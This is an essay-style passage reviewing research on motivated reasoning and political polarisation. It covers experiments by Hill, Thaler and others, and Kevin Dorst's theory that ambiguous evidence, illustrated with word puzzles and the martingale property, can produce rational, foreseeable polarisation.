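People can make the mistakes described so far even if they don't care what the answer is. *Motivated reasoning*, by contrast, means evaluating evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants to hold. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters rarely suffer for being wrong about crime or the climate, and there may be little to stop them from believing what they like.

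In *Too Much Information & The Death of Political Consensus*, Cremin (2023) models people who learn partly from their own experience and partly by watching what others do. They learn correctly from their own experience, but when they learn from others, they start from a prior that favours their side and reject evidence against it altogether if that evidence is too strong.

Suppose Ann wants the scheme to have failed. A neutral person would start with a probability of 0.5 that it worked, but Ann starts at 0.25. If other people's choices provide evidence that would move a neutral person to 0.7, Ann moves to 0.44. If the evidence would move a neutral person to 0.9, she rejects it and stays at 0.25. Stronger evidence can therefore persuade her less than weaker evidence.

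In this model, people with opposite wishes can't settle on the same choice if their own experiences are too informative. Even unbiased people learn less, because they rely on neighbours who may have rejected everything they heard. They can still learn the truth if they have enough neighbours.

Cremin bases the contrast between private and social evidence on laboratory research. In a 2022 experiment by John Conlon and colleagues, participants guessed the mix of coloured balls in a jar. They updated their guesses correctly after drawing a ball themselves, but not after watching another participant draw one. Nobody had a political reason to prefer one colour, so motives may not explain all of people's resistance to what others tell them.

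### How people respond to political evidence

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) produced some of the best-known evidence for motivated reasoning about politics. They asked students to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action as fairly as they could, but the students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The students also spent longer on opposing arguments and thought of more objections to them. When they could choose what to read, they tended to choose arguments from their own side. The students with the strongest views and the most political knowledge ended up with more extreme attitudes.

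Biased ratings of arguments don't necessarily lead to polarised opinions. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, participants read several arguments on social and political subjects and rated them according to their existing beliefs, but their opinions did not polarise afterwards.

Guess and Coppock looked for *backlash*, which occurs when evidence against someone's view strengthens that view. They repeated the death-penalty experiment and ran others on gun control and the minimum wage, randomly assigning people to see different evidence. They found no backlash, even among people who seemed most likely to show it.

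Even without backlash, people may move less than they should. Hill could measure this because participants knew that each signal about a political fact had a 75% chance of being correct. One true statement was that median household income had fallen by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, under President Obama. After four signals, the average probability Democrats gave this statement rose from 50% to 70%, and the Republican average rose from 63% to 74%, so the gap between the parties narrowed. But a Bayesian who started at the overall average of 58% and saw three correct signals and one wrong one would have reached 92%.

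Measured in log odds, the signals that agreed with a person's first belief had 106% of the effect that Bayes' rule requires, which is not significantly different from 100%, while those that disagreed had 59%. In the experiment by Fryer and colleagues, by contrast, participants seemed to exaggerate summaries that agreed with them and to read contrary ones fairly accurately, although the pattern may not hold up in a larger study.

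Opinion polls give people repeated evidence about something that changes. In *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns* (2022), Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller distinguish two reasons why voters might hardly respond to a poll that is bad for their candidate: they may think the poll is imprecise, or they may accept its precision but cling to an earlier belief. In an experiment with a series of polls, Democrats responded more when their candidate was winning than when the candidate was losing, mainly because they clung to their earlier beliefs after bad polls rather than because they thought those polls less precise. Whether the polls came from Fox or the more liberal channel MSNBC made no clear difference. In a separate experiment, people were given different initial beliefs about a fictional race, and these beliefs tended to converge as more polls arrived.

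### Telling motives from priors

People have good reasons to treat some reports with suspicion. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) imagines a friend in Berkeley, California, who says a coyote walked past her house. Coyotes live in the nearby hills, so it is reasonable to believe her. If she says she saw a polar bear, it is reasonable to assume she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. Anyone who knew which animals live near Berkeley would believe the first report and reject the second, even though doing so looks like confirmation bias.

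Many experiments on motivated reasoning run into this problem. In a common design, researchers show people a study and randomly vary whether its conclusion suits their party. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that party loyalty may not be the reason when members of both parties rate the study more highly if it suits their side. Democrats and Republicans also have different prior beliefs about the subject, so changing the conclusion changes both whether people like it and whether they find it plausible, and random assignment can't separate these two effects.

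Measuring people's beliefs before and after the evidence may not help either. The political scientist Andrew Little showed in 2021 that, in one natural model of motivated reasoning, a person with a motive updates exactly like a Bayesian with a different prior. Suppose Ann would give the policing scheme odds of 1 to 1 without wishful thinking, which always divides her odds by 3. She therefore tells a researcher that her odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 then raises the unbiased odds to 4 to 1, so Ann's new answer is 4 to 3, or 0.57. A Bayesian who started at 0.25 would have given the same two answers.

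Fryer and colleagues say that "no experiment can really reject Bayesian updating", since some unusual background belief could always explain participants' responses. But some designs leave much less room for such explanations.

Michael Thaler (2024) designed an experiment in which people's motives could affect their judgments but their prior beliefs should not. He asked Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. For each question, people gave a guess they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants had to judge which.

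Suppose the message is "higher". A truthful source would send it if the answer was higher, and a lying source would send it if the answer was lower. The participant gave each possibility a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not affect their trust in the source, whatever they believed beforehand. Participants nevertheless trusted the source more when its message suited their politics.

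Priors about the subject can't easily explain this. The design's main weakness is that it depends on people's guesses being the midpoints of their beliefs. If Republicans, for instance, tended to give guesses less favourable to their party than what they believed, they would have good reason to trust a message that the true answer was more favourable than their guess.

Changing the order of the evidence, as Little and Nunnari did, is another good test of Bayes' rule, but a weaker test of motives. Fryer and colleagues show that order also matters when people merely store their interpretations of ambiguous reports. Someone slightly inclined to believe a claim who sees favourable reports first will read later ambiguous ones as favourable. If the same person sees two unfavourable reports first, they may read all the ambiguous ones as unfavourable and end up disbelieving the claim. This can happen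 even if they have no preference about the answer.

Comparing political questions with neutral ones helps separate political motives from other causes of bias. In a second experiment, Hill asked 395 people about a political fact and about the length of a particular day in Doha, Qatar. Even on the Doha question, people gave more weight to signals that agreed with their first guess. Signals that disagreed had 76% of the correct effect on the Doha question and 55% on the political one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Much of what looks like political bias may therefore be a general reluctance to abandon a first guess, though political motives perhaps add to it.

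### How people can move together and stay apart

Bartels found that supporters and opponents of President Bush changed their ratings of him in parallel without coming closer together. In experiments, too, people on both sides usually move in the direction of the evidence. One can use Hill's estimates to show that biased reasoning could still be the cause of lasting disagreement even when both sides move in the same direction.

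Suppose the policing scheme works, and reports on it are right 60% of the time. Ann starts out believing there is a 30% chance that it works, and Ben a 70% chance. Both give 106% of the correct weight to reports that agree with their starting belief and 59% to reports that disagree, as Hill's participants did on average.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| After one favourable report | 0.35 | 0.78 |
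| After one unfavourable report instead | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| After 20 reports, 12 of them favourable | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| After 100 reports, 60 of them favourable | 0.02 | Above 0.99 |

Any single report moves Ann and Ben in the same direction, so an experimenter who showed them only one would find neither backlash nor divergence. But Ann gives too little weight to the favourable reports, and her errors accumulate. After a hundred reports, she and Ben have moved in opposite directions and are further apart than when they started.

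With these weights, people who start out wrong move towards the truth only if more than about 64% of reports are right. Hill's signals were right 75% of the time, and his participants moved towards the truth. Much political news is probably less reliable than that. The 64% figure assumes that people keep the same bias when reports are less reliable and stay biased towards their first belief however much they learn. No experiment has followed anyone long enough to check.

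It also assumes perfect memory, whereas Hill's participants seemed to forget. From one round to the next, they kept only about 61% of their previous belief, again measured in log odds. At that rate, evidence would stop accumulating after a few rounds. Even with signals that were correct 75% of the time, people who started on the correct side would level off at a probability of about 0.82 for the truth, and those who started on the wrong side at about 0.61. Both groups would lean towards the truth, but a gap of about 20 percentage points would remain between them. The 61% estimate probably exaggerates the forgetting, since careless answers would also weaken the link between each reported belief and the one before.

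## Polarisation that people can foresee in themselves

If someone gives unwelcome reports too little weight, an observer can predict which way their opinions will shift. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can often predict how their own opinions will shift too, and that standard Bayesian explanations of polarisation can't account for this.

### The martingale property

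A Bayesian's present probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This is the *martingale property*, which philosophers often call reflection. With P for the present probability and P* for the later one:

P(H) = expected value of P*(H)

Suppose a Bayesian gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and sees a 70% chance of ending up at 0.6. In the other 30% of cases, their probability must average about 0.27, because 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.27 ≈ 0.5. A Bayesian can therefore be fairly confident that their probability will rise, but only if the less likely fall would be large enough to balance the rise.

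Ann's first burglary report shows why. News of a fall raised her probability that the policing scheme works from 0.20 to 0.33, because the scheme works in 12 of the 36 imagined cities where burglaries fall. The opposite news would have lowered it to 0.125, because the scheme works in 8 of the other 64. Together the two groups contain all 20 cities where the scheme works, so her average later probability, weighted by how likely each report was, has to be the 0.20 she started with.

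*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how to test people for this without knowing what evidence they saw. The test measures uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the squared change in p. On average, a Bayesian's movement must equal the fall in their uncertainty. In Ann's case both are 0.01. People fail the test if their opinions keep swinging but they don't become more certain.

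### A student on the way to college

In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst imagines Nathan, who has no firm political opinions and is about to move to a liberal university in a liberal city. In a study Dorst cites, 30.3% of students became more liberal at college and 16.8% became more conservative. If Nathan has no reason to think he is unusual, it seems he should expect, on average, to become more liberal, but that expectation would violate the martingale property.

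The percentages alone don't prove a violation, because the shifts would cancel out if those to the right were 1.8 times as large as those to the left. Dorst concedes that such figures make a violation hard to prove, and offers another argument that doesn't depend on which way Nathan goes.

The claims that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety both divide the parties. (The first is a value judgement, but two factual claims would work equally well.) Nathan gives each claim a probability of 0.5 and sees no connection between them, so he also gives a probability of 0.5 that they are both true or both false. He knows that most people end up accepting both or rejecting both. Suppose he sees a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% sure that both are true, and a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% sure that both are false. His expected later probability that they are both true or both false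 is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, above his present 0.5.

Nathan might already suspect some connection, so Dorst gives a more general version. *Covariance* measures how strongly two things go together. For a standard Bayesian,

covariance of the claims now = expected covariance of the claims later + covariance of the two later opinions

The last term is positive, because if Nathan moves right on abortion, he will probably move right on guns too. So the equation holds only if he expects that he will later see the claims as less closely connected than he does now, which Dorst considers bizarre.

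It can be reasonable to expect the two claims to be both true or both false. Suppose Nathan thinks one party is right about 85% of questions and the other is wrong about 85%, but has no idea which is which. He then starts with a probability of 0.745 that the claims are both true or both false. If he later decides that the Republicans are the reliable party, he will give each claim a probability of 0.85, and the probability that they are both true or both false will still be 0.745. The claims were connected only because he didn't know whom to trust, and the connection disappears once he thinks he knows. Nathan can therefore be a standard Bayesian if he begins with a strong belief of this kind. Probably few undecided people do. In Coppock and Green's experiments, changing people's minds on one issue hardly affected their opinions on others.

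### Why background beliefs and distrust don't help

Many Bayesian models allow two people to diverge after seeing the same evidence, but Dorst points out that those people can't predict the divergence beforehand. In the chess example, learning that White was ahead moved Ann from 0.60 to 0.74 and Ben from 0.40 to 0.26. If Black had been ahead, Ann would have moved to 0.44 and Ben to 0.56. Before they looked at the board, each person's expected change was zero. Only someone who had already seen the board could predict that they would diverge.

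The same holds when a person distrusts the source. When Ben, at 0.80, half suspected the local newspaper of a slant against the policing scheme, an unfavourable verdict lowered his probability to 0.69. A favourable one would have raised it to 0.95, and the average, weighted by how likely he thought each verdict, is again 0.80. A Bayesian corrects for a slant they know about, so one who planned to read only the most alarming reports about the climate could not expect to end up more alarmed. Dorst thinks people obviously do expect such reading to make them more alarmed, which is partly why they try to avoid one-sided news.

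Models of faulty reasoning, such as Rabin and Schrag's, can produce shifts in opinion that people could foresee. But Dorst objects that anyone who foresaw such a shift would also expect it to make them less accurate, so these models can't show that the shift is rational.

### Evidence that is hard to read

In Dorst's own theory, evidence is *ambiguous* when a rational person should be unsure what it supports. The main example is a word puzzle in which people have a few seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to make an English word. People who think of "planet" know the answer, while the rest may wonder whether they are missing something obvious.

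Suppose Ann has seven seconds to solve a word puzzle. She knows that it has a solution if a fair coin landed heads and none if the coin landed tails. When there is a solution, she finds it half the time. The table compares an ordinary Bayesian's probability for heads with the one Dorst thinks Ann should have.

| | Chance | Ordinary Bayesian | Dorst's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
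| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Average** | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The ordinary Bayesian learns only whether the search succeeded, so a failed search has the same effect whether or not there was a word to find. Dorst supposes that a string with a hidden solution looks a little more like a word. Ann should respond to this hint, although she can't be certain she has noticed it. Her probabilities are then at least as accurate as the ordinary Bayesian's in every row. Yet she can work out in advance that they will average 0.58, because they rise a lot when there is a word and fall less when there isn't.

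Dorst counts a change of opinion as rational if the person expects it to make their decisions no worse, whatever those decisions are about. This standard implies the martingale property if rational people are always certain which opinion is rational. Dorst proves that if they can be unsure which opinion is rational, they may meet the standard and still violate the property.

### From word puzzles to politics

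Small foreseeable shifts can add up. Suppose Ann does 100 of these puzzles, each with its own coin. At the start she thinks there is a 46% chance that more than half of the coins land heads. After a typical run she will put that chance at about 97%. If Ben's puzzles have solutions when the coins land tails, he will end at about 2%, and both of them could have predicted at the start roughly where they would end up.

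Dorst acknowledges that when Ann starts, she can't regard her final opinion as an improvement, because she thinks it will be wrong about half the time. She approves of each step only because she forgets the letters after each puzzle, and because Dorst uses a weaker standard, which requires a step to improve only her decisions about the questions she cares about, such as how the coins landed. Dorst suspects that a stricter standard that also covered questions about which opinions are rational would rule out the whole sequence.

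In politics, people search for flaws in arguments, and Ann and Ben may both spend more time examining studies that contradict them. If they find a flaw, they have a clear reason to dismiss the study, and if they don't, they may be unsure what to think. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that it is reasonable to examine surprising studies more closely, but that people who know they do this should take it into account. Someone who looks for flaws on only one side shouldn't be surprised to find them only there. Dorst replies that if failed searches are ambiguous, opinions will shift even when people know how they are searching. People also tend to be better at finding flaws in arguments against their own side, so they may examine those arguments because they expect to learn more, even if they don't want to reach a particular answer.

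The effect of a single study could be very small. In one of Dorst's examples, someone assigns a probability of 0.25 to the claim that guns increase safety, then looks for flaws in a study that supports it. Their expected probability afterwards is 0.242. Explaining a large gap between partisans would take a great many such studies.

Dorst extends the idea to people who hear arguments mostly from one side. If these people recognise good arguments more easily than bad ones, they should expect to be persuaded on average. Dorst admits to having no decisive case that real arguments work this way.

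### The word-puzzle experiment

Dorst recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant saw evidence about four coin tosses and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. For some participants, the evidence was word puzzles. A solvable puzzle meant heads for one group and tails for another.

The remaining participants saw marbles drawn from urns. In the heads version, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin landed heads, and no black marbles if it landed tails. A black marble proved heads, while any other colour was weak evidence of tails. Like the puzzles, the marbles gave strong evidence for one side and weak evidence for the other, but it was clear how to interpret them. If people polarised only because they underreacted to weak evidence, the marbles should have had the same effect as the puzzles.

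| Average confidence in heads afterwards | Strong evidence only for heads | Strong evidence only for tails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The gap was significantly larger with word puzzles. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* reports that people overreact to weak signals, a tendency that would have pushed the groups in the opposite direction.

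The evidence for Dorst's explanation of the gap is less convincing. If the explanation is right, then among people who said they had found no word, those whose puzzle had a solution should have been more confident that one existed. Their average confidence was 42.0%, against 39.0% for those whose puzzle had none, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dorst then reclassified everyone who was less than 100% confident as not having found a word, which was not part of the original plan. This raised the averages to 52.3% and 44.6%. The difference was now statistically significant, but the averages were still far from the 67% and 33% in the simple model.

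Participants may simply have failed to treat an unsuccessful search as evidence. When a puzzle had no solution, their average confidence that it had one stayed close to 50%, whereas a Bayesian who finds half of all solutions would drop to 33%. News viewers make the same mistake when they ignore what a channel leaves out. The marbles don't rule out this explanation, because a coloured marble is much harder to overlook than the absence of an idea.

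On Dorst's theory, people should also become more accurate as they move apart. The groups' average answers did move closer to the truth, but individual answers varied widely. The published averages and standard deviations imply a mean squared error of about 0.249 for individual answers after the puzzles, compared with 0.250 if every answer had stayed at 50%.

### Whether people foresee their own shifts

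Dorst notes that the experiment shows only that the experimenter could predict the shifts, not that participants could. The college figures have the same limitation, since they record how students changed but not what the students had expected. Dorst claims that people are *in a position* to expect such changes, whether or not they do.

The best individual case in *Rational Polarization* is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of their meaning and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion yet, but he could have predicted that he would come to accept the distinction if he went to Oxford and reject it if he went to Harvard.

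A reader of Dorst's essay on Nathan objected that liberals may choose to go to college. A student who picks a liberal university may already lean left, in which case part of the later shift reveals an opinion they already had. A direct test would be to ask new students how probable they expect to consider particular factual claims in four years, and then interview them again after that time.

### Whether to shift at once

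Nathan already has a reason to hold more liberal beliefs if he expects to learn things at college that will justify them, but not if he expects only to give in to his friends. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) makes a related distinction between learning and other changes for the better, which the usual reflection principle covers, and forgetting and other changes for the worse, which need a separate principle. On this view, a foreseeable shift is a sign that Nathan either hasn't yet used what he knows or expects to reason badly.

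Dorst needs a third possibility, a change of opinion that is an improvement but that nobody should make in advance. The word puzzle is a good candidate. Ann knows the coin is fair, so it would be silly for her to raise her confidence to 0.58 before she sees any letters.

A comment on the essay *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* tries to turn this into a losing bet. In a version adapted to Ann's case, a buyer pays her 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. After the search, the buyer also buys from her a ticket worth $1 if it landed tails, at a price equal to her probability for tails. One ticket must win, so the buyer always collects $1. In Dorst's model, the two tickets together cost 92 cents on average, so Ann loses an average of 8 cents per round.

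Ann is not guaranteed to lose money, because the second ticket may cost nothing, 33 cents or 67 cents, and at 67 cents she makes a profit. Dorst's standard protects her only against bets whose terms are fixed in advance. For example, she can refuse to sell the tails ticket for 42 cents before the search. But an ordinary Bayesian who traded at their own probabilities would break even, so Ann's way of updating costs her money.

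### How much of Bayesian theory survives

Dorst still represents beliefs as probabilities. The conference abstract *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* (2022) faults a narrower assumption, that evidence always answers a fixed question and people know which answer they received. By contrast, *Martingale Score* (2025), which uses the martingale property to test language models' reasoning, calls it "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality".

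*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* argues that the ambiguity disappears if one describes the evidence properly. If a string looks like a word to Ann, her impression is an observation. She can estimate how often she would have that impression when the string has a solution and when it doesn't, and then apply Bayes' rule. The essay accepts that real people often violate the martingale property, since nobody can keep track of so many probabilities, but treats each violation as a lapse in rationality. Dorst had anticipated this reply in *Rational Polarization*, where he holds that someone can be sensitive to a difference without being able to tell for certain which side of it they are on.

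In the simple model, Ann's probability should be 2/3 only if there is a word she has missed. If she knew both that her probability was 2/3 and that she was rational, she could conclude that there was a word. She must therefore doubt one or the other. In Dorst's 2023 account, she doubts that her opinion is the rational one. Dorst (2025), in *book seminar on bias and polarization*, describes a book manuscript in which people are instead unsure what their own beliefs are. That is easier to accept, given how imprecise most people's degrees of belief are.

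Philosophers disagree about whether rational people can be unsure what rationality requires. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers treating one's own reasoning like any other instrument, which may be more or less reliable. It argues that this approach cannot coherently allow for real uncertainty about what is rational, and suggests a Bayesian way to handle self-doubt without it. The question matters a great deal if *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* (Hedden and Dorst 2021) is right that nearly all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think.

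Dorst has also proposed a mechanism based on limited attention, in a February 2024 essay listed on the blog *Stranger Apologies*. Suppose burglary fell in half of all districts, and Ben notices the burglary figure in a report only when it shows a fall. He becomes certain of a fall in those districts and stays at 0.5 on the others, so his average confidence in a fall is 0.75, even though everything he noticed was true. He could correct the error by treating his failure to notice a fall as evidence that there wasn't one, but only if he knew his own habits of attention.
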